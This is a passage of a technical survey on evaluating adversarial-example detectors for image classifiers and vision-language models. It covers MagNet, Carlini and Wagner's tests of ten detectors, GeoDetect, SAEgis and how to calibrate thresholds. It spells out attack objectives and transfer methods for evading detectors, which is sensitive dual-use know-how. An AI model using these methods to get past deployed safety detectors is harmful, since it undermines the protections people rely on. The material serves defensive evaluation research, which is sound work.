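1. Collect data similar to the defender's training data. A spammer can gather ordinary and spam emails from another source, for instance.
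2. Train a detector of the same type on these data. If the real system answers queries, use its answers as labels, so that the copy learns to imitate its mistakes too.
3. Run a perfect-knowledge attack on the copy.
4. Submit the resulting images to the real system.

The attacker needs a safety margin in step 3, since the copy and the original will disagree on borderline images. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a setting for this, the confidence κ. Write Z_i for the logit of label i and t for the target label. The part of the attack that concerns the label is

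ℓ(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

The parameter κ sets how far the target label's logit must be above the next highest before the search can stop. For example, κ = 20 requires a lead of 20, whereas a tie is enough when κ = 0. A larger κ requires a bigger change to the image, but makes the image more likely to keep the target label on a network with slightly different parameters. An attacker can also gain a margin by training several surrogates and searching for an image that fools them all.

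Biggio and colleagues found that a search that only lowers the surrogate's score can end up among inputs unlike anything in the training data, where the surrogate's score is a poor guide to the real model's score. They added a term that pulls the search towards regions where legitimate examples are common. This requires larger changes to the input, but the surrogate is more reliable in those regions.

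Transfer also complicates the measurement of distortion, because images that must transfer need larger changes even when there is no detector. If an evaluator compares a direct attack on an undefended classifier with a transferred attack on a defended one, the extra distortion could come from the detector or from the transfer. When the classifier and detector are a single network, Carlini and Wagner therefore use transferred attacks on both the undefended and the defended classifier.

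### MagNet

MagNet shows how much a published claim can depend on the assumed attacker. It uses autoencoders, networks that learn to compress natural images and reconstruct them. An autoencoder trained on handwritten digits reproduces a normal digit well and an unusual image badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as the detector score:

g(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖

where ae(x) is the reconstruction. On CIFAR-10, MagNet also compares the classifier's probabilities for x and for ae(x). If no detector flags the image, the classifier receives a reconstruction instead of the original, which is meant to remove any small alteration that the detectors missed. An attack achieves joint success if the image passes the detectors and its reconstruction gets a wrong label.

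Meng and Chen set the thresholds to flag very few natural images, at most 0.1% for each detector on MNIST. They then attacked the bare classifier and passed the resulting images to the complete MagNet system. The L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which beat the undefended classifier every time, succeeded against the complete system on 0.5% of MNIST images and 6.3% of CIFAR-10 images. At higher values of κ, MagNet still stopped more than 99% of the attacks on MNIST and more than 80% on CIFAR-10. Meng and Chen acknowledged that an attacker who knew the parameters could fool the reconstruction step every time, and that MagNet might have done well only because existing attacks were too weak.

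Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, repeated the test with a limited-knowledge attacker. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, separate from the 16 in the system under attack, and solved

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σ ℓ_j(x′) + d · Σ max(g_j(x′) − τ_j, 0)

The first sum runs over the attacker's reconstruction networks and is small when the classifier gives the target label to every reconstruction. The second runs over the attacker's detectors and is zero when all of them accept the image. The attacker never uses the defender's autoencoders, but the images still transferred to the defender's system 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10, with target labels chosen at random.

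A year later, *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker didn't need to know about MagNet to evade it. Like Meng and Chen, Lu and colleagues attacked the undefended classifier. They used EAD, a variant of the Carlini-Wagner attack that adds a penalty on the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. The penalty removes small changes to unimportant pixels, so the alteration is concentrated in fewer places.

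| Test | Attacker's knowledge | Attack | Joint success, MNIST | Joint success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng | Zero | Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0.5% | 6.3% |
| Lu and colleagues | Zero | Carlini-Wagner, L2, best κ | 10% | 52% |
| Lu and colleagues | Zero | EAD, best settings | 90.2% | 79.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner | Limited | Carlini-Wagner adapted to MagNet | 99% | 100% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Lu and colleagues trained their own MagNet and could not make it as strong as Meng and Chen had reported. On CIFAR-10, their copy let through 52% of the Carlini-Wagner images, against fewer than 20% in the original tests, so part of the 79.8% may be due to the copy's weakness. The MNIST result is more convincing because the copy stopped at least 90% of Carlini-Wagner images at every confidence setting but less than 10% of images from the best EAD setting. Carlini and Wagner also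 trained their own models, using Meng and Chen's code for MNIST and the paper's description for CIFAR-10.

MagNet's original result therefore applied only to the attacks that Meng and Chen had tried. A different attack reversed it on MNIST even though the attacker knew no more than before, so passing a zero-knowledge evaluation is weak evidence that a detector is robust.

### Secret randomness

Meng and Chen had anticipated an attacker who knew MagNet's design. They trained several autoencoders and had MagNet choose between them at random, much as a cipher relies on a secret key. In a test on CIFAR-10 with eight autoencoders, the classifier's accuracy on adversarial images was 0% when MagNet used the autoencoder the attacker had targeted and more than 90% when it used a different one. With a random choice, accuracy was 80% to 82%.

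Nearly all of that protection comes from the attacker's chance of guessing the wrong autoencoder, since 7/8 × 92.5% ≈ 81%. If MagNet drew a new autoencoder for every image and the attacker could submit the same image ten times, the attacker would have a 1 − (7/8)¹⁰ ≈ 74% chance of getting the right autoencoder at least once. The test was also lenient in other ways. Meng and Chen removed the detectors, because the published attack could handle only one network, and they set κ to 0, which produces the images least likely to transfer.

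The comparison with a cipher fails because a single image can fool many autoencoders at once. A wrong guess at a cipher key normally reveals nothing, so the attacker must search an enormous number of keys. Eight autoencoders amount to only a three-bit key, and adding more would not necessarily help. Carlini and Wagner's attack used 32 autoencoders that were not even in the defender's collection, and its images still fooled the one that MagNet picked.

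A perfect-knowledge attacker has all the stored autoencoders and knows the probability of drawing each one, but doesn't know which will be drawn next. An attack on a randomized detector should therefore minimize the average penalty over many possible draws. The evaluator should state how many attempts the attacker gets.

### An unknown threshold

A defender who publishes the detector but keeps its threshold secret gains little protection, because the attacker can aim for a lower score than necessary. Biggio and colleagues recommend doing so even when the attacker knows the threshold, since a small adjustment to it would stop an image that only just passes. Against MagNet, Carlini and Wagner set the thresholds of their surrogate detectors to flag 1% of natural images, while the real ones flagged 0.1%. In their study of ten detectors, they assumed a defender willing to reject half of all natural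 images.

An attacker who has a copy of the detector but does not know its threshold can run it on natural images, see which scores are normal, and aim for the middle of that range. The defender cannot respond by lowering the threshold very far, because the detector would then flag more natural images. Keeping the threshold secret still has some effect, because the attacker must use part of the perturbation budget on a margin that may be unnecessary.

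### The case for assuming perfect knowledge

Most researchers who test detectors judge claims of robustness against an attacker with perfect knowledge, although few real attackers have it. The argument for this standard has several premises, some stronger than others.

One assumption is that attackers will learn or guess the detector's design. This is true of published detectors, since their papers describe them in detail and often come with code. Biggio and Roli's point about animal pictures implies that attackers can also learn or guess the training data, at least roughly. But neither gives an attacker the trained classifier's parameters, which Demontis and colleagues grant are unlikely to be obtained in practice. How unlikely depends on where the detector runs. Drebin can run on a phone, where a determined attacker might extract its parameters, whereas a detector on a company's own server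 is much harder to copy.

Another premise is that secret parameters protect little because attacks transfer. The attack on MagNet is strong evidence for this, but it covers one design, tested on small images by attackers who knew how to build close copies. Secrecy may also force attackers to make larger changes to the images. Successful attacks needed an average L2 change of 1.64 on an undefended MNIST classifier and 2.25 on MagNet, or 37% more. On CIFAR-10, the average rose by half, from 0.30 to 0.45. Carlini and Wagner did not report a perfect-knowledge attack on MagNet, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the increase came from MagNet itself and how much from hiding its parameters.

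The strongest argument for assuming perfect knowledge is that an attacker who knows less can't do better. If no attacker with perfect knowledge can exceed a joint success rate of 5%, nobody else can, and the defender need not guess what attackers know. Demontis and colleagues keep the perfect-knowledge scenario for this reason, as an upper limit on the damage and a reference for judging the other scenarios. However, the measured limit will be too low if the attack used to measure it is weak.

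Assuming perfect knowledge can also be far too pessimistic. If an attack fools both the classifier and the detector 80% of the time with perfect knowledge but only 10% of the time with limited knowledge, the detector could be useful to a company that keeps its parameters secret. An evaluation should report both rates, because the difference shows how much protection would be lost if the parameters leaked. A paper that claims only limited-knowledge robustness should still test its defence with attacks built on a copy of that defence, as Carlini and Wagner recommend, because images built on the undefended classifier are a much weaker test.

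### GeoDetect and the missing reference batch

Some attackers don't fit the standard levels. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector for vision-language models, which convert images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings so that matching pairs lie close together. The detector compares an image's embedding with those of a randomly chosen batch of clean images, the reference batch. One version of its score, k-NN, is the average distance to the ten nearest neighbours in the batch. Another, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), uses the way distances to a point's neighbours grow to estimate how many dimensions the data occupy around that point.

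In their adaptive test, the attacker knows the model, the type of detector, the score and the rule for setting the threshold. The attack maximizes

L_main − 0.1 × g(x′)

where L_main rewards disruption of the model and g is the k-NN or LID score. The attacker computes g with one reference batch, and GeoDetect then scores the image with another. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues call this full white-box access. If GeoDetect always used the same batch, that would be wrong, since the batch would be part of the detector and a perfect-knowledge attacker should have it. Because GeoDetect draws the batch at random, the test is closer to a case of secret randomness. A stronger attacker would average the score over many batches instead of relying on one.

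The table gives the AUC in per cent before and after adaptation, for an attack that alters only the image. The AUC is the chance that the detector scores a random adversarial input higher than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Flickr30k and COCO are collections of captioned photographs, and the rows are four vision-language models.

| Model | k-NN, Flickr30k | k-NN, COCO | LID, Flickr30k | LID, COCO |
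|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 100.0 → 67.8 | 100.0 → 74.5 | 98.5 → 83.8 | 99.5 → 93.1 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 100.0 → 61.2 | 100.0 → 68.4 | 99.4 → 31.6 | 100.0 → 83.8 |
| ALBEF | 99.8 → 51.4 | 98.5 → 71.5 | 95.0 → 71.8 | 91.8 → 89.9 |
| TCL | 96.1 → 51.3 | 98.0 → 74.2 | 90.9 → 77.2 | 89.3 → 88.7 |

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues conclude that GeoDetect still reliably separates adversarial from clean inputs on all the models. The results support this for LID on COCO. They contradict it for k-NN on Flickr30k, where two of the four values are within two points of chance, and for LID with the second CLIP model, where the detector usually scored adversarial images as more normal than clean ones.

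The adaptive attack also seems weak. The AUC was higher after adaptation in eight of the 40 pairs of results across both scores, both collections and all the attacks tested. With LID on Flickr30k, for example, the AUC for an attack on ALBEF's combined representation of image and text rose from 74.3% to 89.8%. Taking the detector into account should not make an attack easier to detect. Some of the rise may come from the settings, because the adaptive tests on ALBEF and TCL used reference batches of 32 instead of 64. But an attacker who knows about GeoDetect can still run the ordinary attack, so with the original settings the AUC against an informed attacker in this example is at most 74.3%.

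## Ten detectors measured against attackers with different knowledge

Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors, taken from seven papers published within about a year of one another, against attackers with different levels of knowledge. These tests help to show how much of each published result was due to the detector and how much was due to a weak or uninformed attacker.

Three of the ten detectors are neural networks trained on adversarial images. Grosse and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, retrain the classifier with an extra class for adversarial images. Gong and colleagues train a separate network that takes the image's pixels as input. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attach a small network to the classifier's inner layers.

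Three more detectors use principal component analysis (PCA), which rewrites an image as a sum of fixed patterns, ordered by how much the training images vary along each one. Hendrycks and Gimpel, in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016), look for unusual weight on the last patterns. Bhagoji and colleagues give the classifier only the first patterns. Li and Li, in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (2016), apply PCA to the classifier's inner layers and pass the results through a cascade of simple classifiers, any of which can reject the image.

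Grosse and colleagues also propose a statistical test for whole batches, and Li and Li also propose a 3 × 3 blur. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) proposes the last two detectors, one based on density and one on dropout. Bhagoji's method and the blur change the input so that attacks might fail, rather than rejecting it, but the study counts them among the ten.

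### Distortion as an outcome measure

Carlini and Wagner report the outcome mainly as mean distortion, the average L2 distance between the original images and the altered ones. Because their attack has no fixed budget, the useful question is how much larger a change the detector forces:

added distortion = (mean distortion with the detector ÷ mean distortion without it) − 1

On MNIST, attacks had to change images by a mean of 2.05 to fool the unprotected classifier. If they must change images by a mean of 2.26 to fool the classifier and also leave a detector no better than guessing, the detector has added 10%.

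This measure makes papers easier to compare, because success rates at a single budget depend on which budget each paper picked. But a mean doesn't show how much the required change varies between images. Suppose every image needs a change of 2 to evade detector A, while half need a change of 1 and half a change of 3 to evade detector B. The mean is 2 for both, but an attacker with a budget of 1.5 never evades A and evades B on half the images.

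A percentage can also make a tiny difference look large. Fooling the unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier took a mean change of 0.169, which is less than one step on the scale from 0 to 255 when spread evenly over all 3,072 pixel values. The 2.05 on MNIST, spread the same way, is about 19 steps. The inner-layer detector raised the CIFAR-10 change by 34%, to roughly one step.

The table gives the results for each detector. A dash means the study reports no separate test at that level of attacker knowledge, in several cases because a weaker attacker had already defeated the detector.

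| Detector | Zero knowledge | Perfect knowledge | Limited knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | 98.5% caught (MNIST) | Evaded every time, 10% added distortion (MNIST) | Evaded 98% of the time (MNIST) |
| Separate network | 98% caught (MNIST) | Evaded every time, 13% added (MNIST) | Same as extra class |
| Inner-layer network | 81% caught at 28% FPR (CIFAR-10) | Evaded, 34% added (CIFAR-10) | Evaded 84% to 98% of the time (CIFAR-10) |
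| PCA on pixels | Worked on MNIST, no signal on CIFAR-10 | Evaded | Evaded |
| Fewer PCA dimensions | – | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network (MNIST) | – |
| PCA cascade, first stage | 62% caught at 37% FPR (MNIST), 56% at 40% (CIFAR-10) | – | – |
| Batch test | No detection on either dataset | – | – |
| Density | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | Evaded, 86% added (MNIST) | Evaded at the same distortion (MNIST) |
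| Dropout | 75% caught (MNIST) | Evaded 98% of the time, 80% added (MNIST) | Evaded 90% to 98% of the time (MNIST) |
| Blur | Stopped 80% of low-confidence attacks (MNIST) | Evaded, nothing added | – |

### What a stronger attack changed

Some of these detectors had looked good only because they were tested against weak attacks. Carlini and Wagner confirmed several of the published results with simple attacks, then switched to their own attack, which was still not designed to evade the detector. They trained the learned detectors on images from the new attack, so unfamiliarity with it can't explain the failures.

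The inner-layer network caught 99% of images from the fast gradient sign method and JSMA. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the best version caught 81% and also flagged 28% of unaltered images. Using larger detectors, different attachment points or several detectors at once did not improve the results much.

The PCA cascade did worse. Its first stage had caught 80% of adversarial images with no false alarms against an older attack. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST, it caught 62% and flagged 37% of unaltered images. A cascade needs a first stage with almost no false alarms, because an unaltered image must pass every stage. If each stage wrongly rejected 37% independently, five stages would reject 1 − 0.63⁵ ≈ 90% of unaltered images. The full cascade rejected 92% of unaltered images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

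An early version of the study reports that the MNIST cascade caught only 8% of adversarial images. This is hard to reconcile with the other results, because a cascade that rejects every image rejected by any stage must catch at least as many as its first stage, unless the thresholds changed. The false-positive rate is enough to rule out the detector whether or not the 8% figure is correct.

The batch test checks whether two sets of images come from the same distribution. It measures the difference between them, shuffles the images into two random halves a thousand times, and checks whether the original difference is unusually large by comparison. With batches of 50, it easily detected both weak attacks on MNIST. It missed the Carlini-Wagner attack with batches of 100, and on CIFAR-10 even with all 10,000 test images. The test compares raw pixels, and the stronger attack hardly changes them.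 Another drawback is that the test needs a batch, which the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) puts at 50 to 100 examples from each attack and class.

### What knowledge of the detector changed

The extra-class detector and the separate network caught 98.5% and 98% of the stronger attack's images on MNIST, and were weak only against attackers who knew about them.

The extra class doesn't require a special attack, because a targeted attack already has to raise the target's logit above all the others, including the adversarial class's. When Carlini and Wagner ran their attack on the retrained network instead of the original one, it succeeded every time, at a mean distortion of 2.26, about 10% more than the attack on the original network needed. The detector caught nearly every image from an attacker who was unaware of it but none from one who knew about it.

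For the separate network, they had to merge two programs into one. Let Z_i(x) be the classifier's logit for label i, and let D(x) be the detector's output, which is positive when it thinks the image is adversarial. They built a single classifier with one extra label:

G_i(x) = Z_i(x) for the ordinary labels

G_extra(x) = (D(x) + 1) × the largest Z_i(x)

Suppose the largest ordinary logit is 8. If D(x) = 0.5, the extra label's value is 12 and it wins, which means the detector rejects the image. If D(x) = −0.5, its value is 4 and the ordinary label wins. An image that G assigns to the target label therefore both fools the classifier and passes the detector, so the standard attack on G searches for both at once. The formula also keeps the extra value on a scale similar to the logits. If the two differed by orders of magnitude, no constant c in the attack would balance them against the size of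 the change.

The same construction beat the inner-layer network. Metzen and colleagues had already tested an attacker who knew about their detector. Their attack combined two gradients, one that raises the classifier's error and one that makes the detector less likely to flag the image. With a weight of 0.3 or 0.4 on the second, the detector's accuracy fell close to chance while the classifier labelled fewer than 30% of the images correctly. They then trained the detector against such attacks, and its accuracy stayed above 70% at every weight. Carlini and Wagner report no test of this hardened version, so their result doesn't directly refute its robustness. But the 70% figure is weak evidence of robustness, because it comes from a simple iterative attack with a perturbation budget of 1 on the 255 scale.

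### The dropout detector and a failed attack

The dropout detector runs the classifier repeatedly with random units switched off and measures how much the outputs disagree. If p₁, …, p_L are the lists of class probabilities from L runs, the score is

U(x) = average of ‖p_j‖₂² − ‖average of p_j‖₂²

which is the sum of the variances of the class probabilities. It is zero if all the runs agree. Suppose that 29 of 30 runs give one label with complete confidence and the other run gives a second label with complete confidence. Then U = 1 − (29² + 1²)/30² ≈ 0.064, more than three times the threshold of 0.02 that Carlini and Wagner used. A single confident dissenter is enough for the detector to reject the image.

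The detection rate fell from 96% on weak attacks to 75% on the Carlini-Wagner attack with no knowledge of the detector. Carlini and Wagner then treated rejection as an extra label whose value depends on U(x), an approach that had worked before. This attack rarely produced an image that both fooled the classifier and passed the detector.

The gradient search made little progress because the objective combined quantities on different scales. U is calculated from probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, while the rest of the attack uses logits, which vary much more, and no value of c suited both.

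Their second objective doesn't contain U at all. They fixed K random choices of which units to switch off, which gave K ordinary networks, and solved

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · (ℓ₁(x′) + ℓ₂(x′) + … + ℓ_K(x′))

where ℓ_j is the usual penalty for failing to get the target label from network j. If all K networks give the target label, a new random network will probably give it too, so the runs agree and U is small. This attack evaded the detector 98% of the time. The altered images had lower uncertainty, on average, than the unaltered ones.

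Anyone who stopped after the first attempt could have reported that the detector withstood an attacker with perfect knowledge. The attacker did have perfect knowledge, and the attack did include the detector, but it failed because its formula was badly chosen. A defence can also make an attack fail. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) discusses defences that give the attacker no useful gradient, a condition called gradient masking, which researchers already knew to be an incomplete defence. In both cases the attack stalls although adversarial images exist nearby. An evaluator whose adaptive attack fails should therefore find out why before concluding that the detector is robust.

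The original paper also had evidence that the dropout score could fail. Feinman and colleagues ran an iterative attack in two ways, stopping as soon as the label changed or continuing well past that point. On CIFAR-10, uncertainty rose for 83.4% of images when the attack stopped early, but for only 4.0% when it continued. Moving an image far into the wrong class made the network's answers more stable than before, even though the attack wasn't designed to do that. The paper's combined detector still caught most of these images because their density was low, which hid the failure of the dropout score.

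### Border pixels on MNIST

The PCA detector shows how a dataset can produce a signal that has little to do with adversarial examples. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that coefficients on the last principal components vary more for adversarial images than for clean ones. Carlini and Wagner also found a large difference on MNIST, even for their own attack.

They traced it to the edges of the pictures. Each MNIST digit sits in the centre of a larger blank grid, so the border is nearly always black. The top two rows are entirely zero in 99.9% of images, and so are the two outer columns on each side. The last 74 of the 784 components consist almost entirely of these border pixels and together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training images. Nothing in existing attacks kept the border unchanged, so they often altered it slightly. Hendrycks and Gimpel's method also divides each coefficient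 by its usual spread, which is practically zero for these components, so it greatly magnifies even slight changes to the border.

Without the last 74 components, most of the difference disappeared. On CIFAR-10, where objects fill the frame, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference. An attacker who knows about the detector can avoid changing the components it uses, and Carlini and Wagner found adversarial images that left all the later components unchanged. In a talk on the study, they concluded that evaluators should separate the artefacts of one attack from intrinsic properties of adversarial examples.

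Bhagoji's defence starts from the same idea but removes the later components from the classifier's input. Fooling a small fully connected network took nearly three times as much distortion when it received only the first 25 components as when it received all 784. But that network was unusually fragile to begin with. A convolutional network, the standard design for images, was more accurate and harder to fool even without the restriction. When Carlini and Wagner applied the same restriction to a convolutional network, it added no robustness.

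### The density detector on two datasets

The density detector compares an image's values in the classifier's last hidden layer with those of training images that have the same label. Writing φ(x) for those values, the density is

K(x) = average over training images s of exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖₂² / σ²)

where σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. A low density is suspicious. On MNIST, the detector caught even the Carlini-Wagner attack when the attacker was unaware of it. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than the originals. The detector rated them more natural than the pictures they came from.

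Feinman and colleagues had reported almost the reverse. In their CIFAR-10 test, 92.4% of images from a Carlini-Wagner attack had a lower density than the originals. They used the L0 version, which changes few pixels by large amounts, and the mean L2 change was 2.70, about 16 times what the L2 version needed in Carlini and Wagner's tests. Their classifier was also less accurate, at 82.6% compared with 91.5% for Carlini and Wagner's. The choice of version probably explains much of the reversal, but no experiment has tested its effect separately from that of the classifier. Results on "the Carlini-Wagner attack" are hard to interpret unless the evaluator states which version was used.

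On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner needed a second stage to evade the detector. They first made an ordinary adversarial image, then started a second search from it that also raised the density. To save time, they estimated the density from 100 random training images. The mean distortion rose to 3.81, enough that people may begin to notice something wrong with the digit.

### Attackers without the detector's parameters

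For the limited-knowledge tests, Carlini and Wagner usually split the training data in half, trained one system on each half, attacked the first and submitted the resulting images to the second. Against the extra-class detector, this succeeded 98% of the time at a mean distortion of 5.3. Transferring images between two unprotected networks had the same success rate at a distortion of 5.1, so the detector added only 4%. Most of the 159% increase over a direct attack on an unprotected network, which took a distortion of 2.05, came from the transfer.

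The inner-layer detector was separate from the classifier, so the attacker could use the real classifier and had to guess only the detector. Images made with no safety margin passed the second detector 84% of the time. Adding a margin raised that rate to 98% and increased the distortion by another 28%.

Hiding the parameters protected the other two detectors even less. The attack on the dropout detector already had to work on random networks that the attacker had never seen, so 90% of its images transferred to a newly trained system. With 15% more distortion, 98% transferred. The attack on the density detector worked equally well when the attacker had 5% of the training data and the defender had the other 95%.

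### How far the results can be trusted

Carlini and Wagner reimplemented seven of the ten detectors, and a poor copy would make a detector look worse than it is. They guarded against this by first reproducing several of the published results on weak attacks. The inner-layer detector is the most doubtful case, because they found it very hard to train. Metzen and colleagues had the same problem. On a ten-class part of ImageNet, one of their detectors did no better than chance against an attack, while another, trained on larger changes from the same attack, reached 78% accuracy on the same test. A better-trained copy might have scored above 81% against an unaware attacker. Better training wouldn't have stopped the perfect-knowledge attack, a simpler form of which also fooled the original detector.

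The study also tested Feinman's two scores separately, although the original paper recommends combining them. An image that evades one score may not evade both. An attacker could include both penalties in one search, but the study doesn't report how much distortion that would need.

MNIST and CIFAR-10 both consist of small images. Carlini and Wagner argue that ImageNet would only be easier for the attacker, because flipping the lowest bit of each pixel can change the label a classifier assigns, while CIFAR-10 needs changes about three times as large and MNIST about ten times as large. This is good evidence that ImageNet classifiers are easier to fool, but applying it to the PCA cascade, which Li and Li had tested on ImageNet, is an extrapolation.

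Some of the defences did force attackers to distort images more. Dropout had the largest effect on CIFAR-10, but its size is uncertain, because the early version of the study reports 95% more distortion and the final version roughly a fivefold increase. Even five times the unprotected mean of 0.169 would change each pixel value by only about four steps out of 255 if spread evenly, and Carlini and Wagner judged the altered images often indistinguishable from the originals. Later work sometimes repeats the ranking of the defences without this context. *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022), which looks for tampering in recordings of brain activity, cites density and dropout uncertainty as the most robust of the ten against white-box attacks. Both did require more distortion than the rest on MNIST, but the attacker still evaded them, and on CIFAR-10 the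 density score failed even against an attacker who didn't know it was in use.

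## Detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate

The detection rate and the false-positive rate (FPR) both depend on the threshold, so evaluators usually choose an FPR, find the threshold that produces it, and count how many adversarial images the detector flags at that threshold.

Accuracy, the share of all images on which the detector decides correctly, can't replace the detection rate and false-positive rate. Carlini and Wagner point out that a detector with 60% accuracy may be very useful or entirely useless. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, a detector that catches 20% of the attacks and flags no clean images has 60% accuracy, and so does one that catches 95% of the attacks but flags 75% of the clean images.

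### Setting the threshold

Suppose an evaluator wants an FPR of 1% and has 2,000 clean images that neither the classifier nor the detector saw in training.

1. Put 1,000 of the images in a calibration set and keep the rest for testing.
2. Compute the detector score g(x) of each calibration image and sort the scores.
3. Set the threshold τ to the eleventh-highest score, so that ten images score above it.
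4. Freeze τ and every other setting of the detector.
5. Run the detector on the other 1,000 clean images and report the FPR there.
6. Attack the frozen system and report the detection rate.

The threshold τ is the (1 − α) quantile of the calibration scores, where α is the chosen FPR. The calibration images must be new to the system. Networks tend to be more confident on images they were trained on, so those images would often get unusually low scores, which would make τ too low and the real FPR higher than α.

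The evaluator must fix the threshold τ before running the attacks. Lowering it slightly afterwards could stop images that only just pass, but an attacker facing the new threshold would have aimed for a lower score. Any change to τ therefore requires new attacks. The same applies to SR@N, which counts joint successes at a fixed FPR.

A detector with several scores needs its thresholds calibrated together. *PASA* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2024) adds random noise to an image and measures how much the classifier's logits change and how much the map of each pixel's contribution to the label changes. It rejects the image if either measurement fails its threshold. If each threshold flagged 5% of clean images, the whole detector would flag between 5% and 10%, depending on how often both flagged the same image.

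### Thresholds tuned on test data or known attacks

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes and found at least three in every paper. One of these mistakes is calibrating a threshold on the test data. If the evaluator sets τ at the 99% quantile of the clean test scores, the FPR on those images is 1% by construction, so that figure doesn't test how the threshold performs on new images. The error this causes is small with thousands of clean images from a stable source, but it matters more when the inputs in use differ from the test set. Arp and colleagues give the example of network traffic, which is so varied that a threshold set on test data may behave quite differently in practice.

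Choosing the threshold that gives the best test result is worse, because it also uses the test labels. *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (Colombo, Picot and colleagues, 2023) reports, among other measures, the lowest error that any single threshold achieves on the test data, which averages 17.9% for its best detector. A defender who has to set the threshold beforehand should expect a higher error on the same data.

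If a defender chooses the threshold τ to catch 95% of images from the fast gradient sign method, images from another attack that score slightly lower may go undetected, and the FPR is left uncontrolled. Calibrating τ on clean images controls the FPR regardless of the attack, but it can't guarantee a detection rate against untested attacks.

Known attacks can also influence a detector whose threshold is set using only clean images. Bhusal and colleagues learn PASA's thresholds this way, but they choose the amount of noise that best separates clean from adversarial images, which requires adversarial images. They also argue that noise should change the classifier's output more for adversarial images on MNIST, but more for clean images on more complex data such as CIFAR-10. The detector's designer therefore needs to look at attacks to know which direction indicates an attack. A fair test of such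 a detector should include attacks that were not used to make these choices.

### A threshold for each class

Some detectors give each class its own threshold, because scores on normal inputs can differ between classes. Suppose a test set of normal images has ten equally common classes, and a single threshold flags 23% of the cats and 3% of every other class. The overall FPR is 0.1 × 23% + 0.9 × 3% = 5%, even though the rate for cats is much higher. Separate thresholds could bring the FPR for every class to 5%.

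A detector with per-class thresholds has to choose the threshold by the label the classifier returns, because the correct label is unknown. The calibration images should also be grouped by returned label. A targeted attacker has some control over the threshold, because picking the target label also picks the threshold. If the detector is easier to evade for one class, the attacker can target that class, so an evaluation should report results by target label as well as on average.

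Setting a separate threshold for each class also requires more data. Dividing 1,000 calibration images among ten classes leaves about 100 for each, so the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate depends on the highest one or two scores in each class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so even 50,000 images would leave only 50 per class, too few to locate a 1% threshold.

### How many clean images an FPR needs

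An FPR measured on a sample has a margin of error, which depends mainly on the number of false alarms. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, assuming the clean images are independent.

| False alarms | Clean images | Measured FPR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 2% | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.003% to 0.56% |
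| 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% to 0.18% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.08% to 0.12% |

Measuring a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.1% takes ten times as many clean images as measuring one of 1% with the same relative precision. If a detector flags none of n clean images, its FPR could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, so an evaluator needs about 3,000 clean images without a false alarm to show that the FPR is below 0.1%. If an evaluator splits the 10,000 images of the CIFAR-10 test set evenly between calibration and testing, they can expect only five false alarms in the test half at an FPR of 0.1%.

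These intervals are too narrow if the images resemble one another. A thousand successive frames from one camera contain much less information than a thousand unrelated photographs.

### A threshold set on 100 images

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) proposes SAEgis, which uses a sparse autoencoder to detect adversarial images given to vision-language models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a model's internal values as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. SAEgis compares 800 clean images with 100 adversarial ones and picks the 256 features whose activity rises most in the adversarial images. It scores a new image by counting how many of these features are active in each part of the image and averaging the counts.

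The threshold is the 98% quantile of the scores of 100 other clean images, for a target FPR of 2%. According to the paper, this ensures that SAEgis flags at most 2% of clean images. That is true of the 100 calibration images, but with two of the 100 scores above the threshold, the true FPR on new images from the same source could be from about 0.6% to 7%.

Each test set contains 100 clean and 100 adversarial images. The paper reports precision (the share of flagged images that are adversarial) and recall (the detection rate), which together give the number of false alarms. When the calibration and test images came from the same collection, a version of SAEgis that averages the scores from three layers had between zero and five false alarms per 100 clean images, and chance alone could explain a count of five.

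The single-layer version raised more false alarms than chance can explain when it was calibrated on everyday pictures and tested on medical ones. Against one attack, its recall was 92% and its precision was 69.1%, so it flagged 92/0.691 ≈ 133 images. That included about 41 of the 100 clean images, when the target was two. The three-layer version had about 13 false alarms in the same test and 22 in its worst test on a new collection. A simpler baseline, which compares the model's internal values with averages for clean and adversarial images, caught every adversarial medical image but flagged about 98 of the 100 clean ones.

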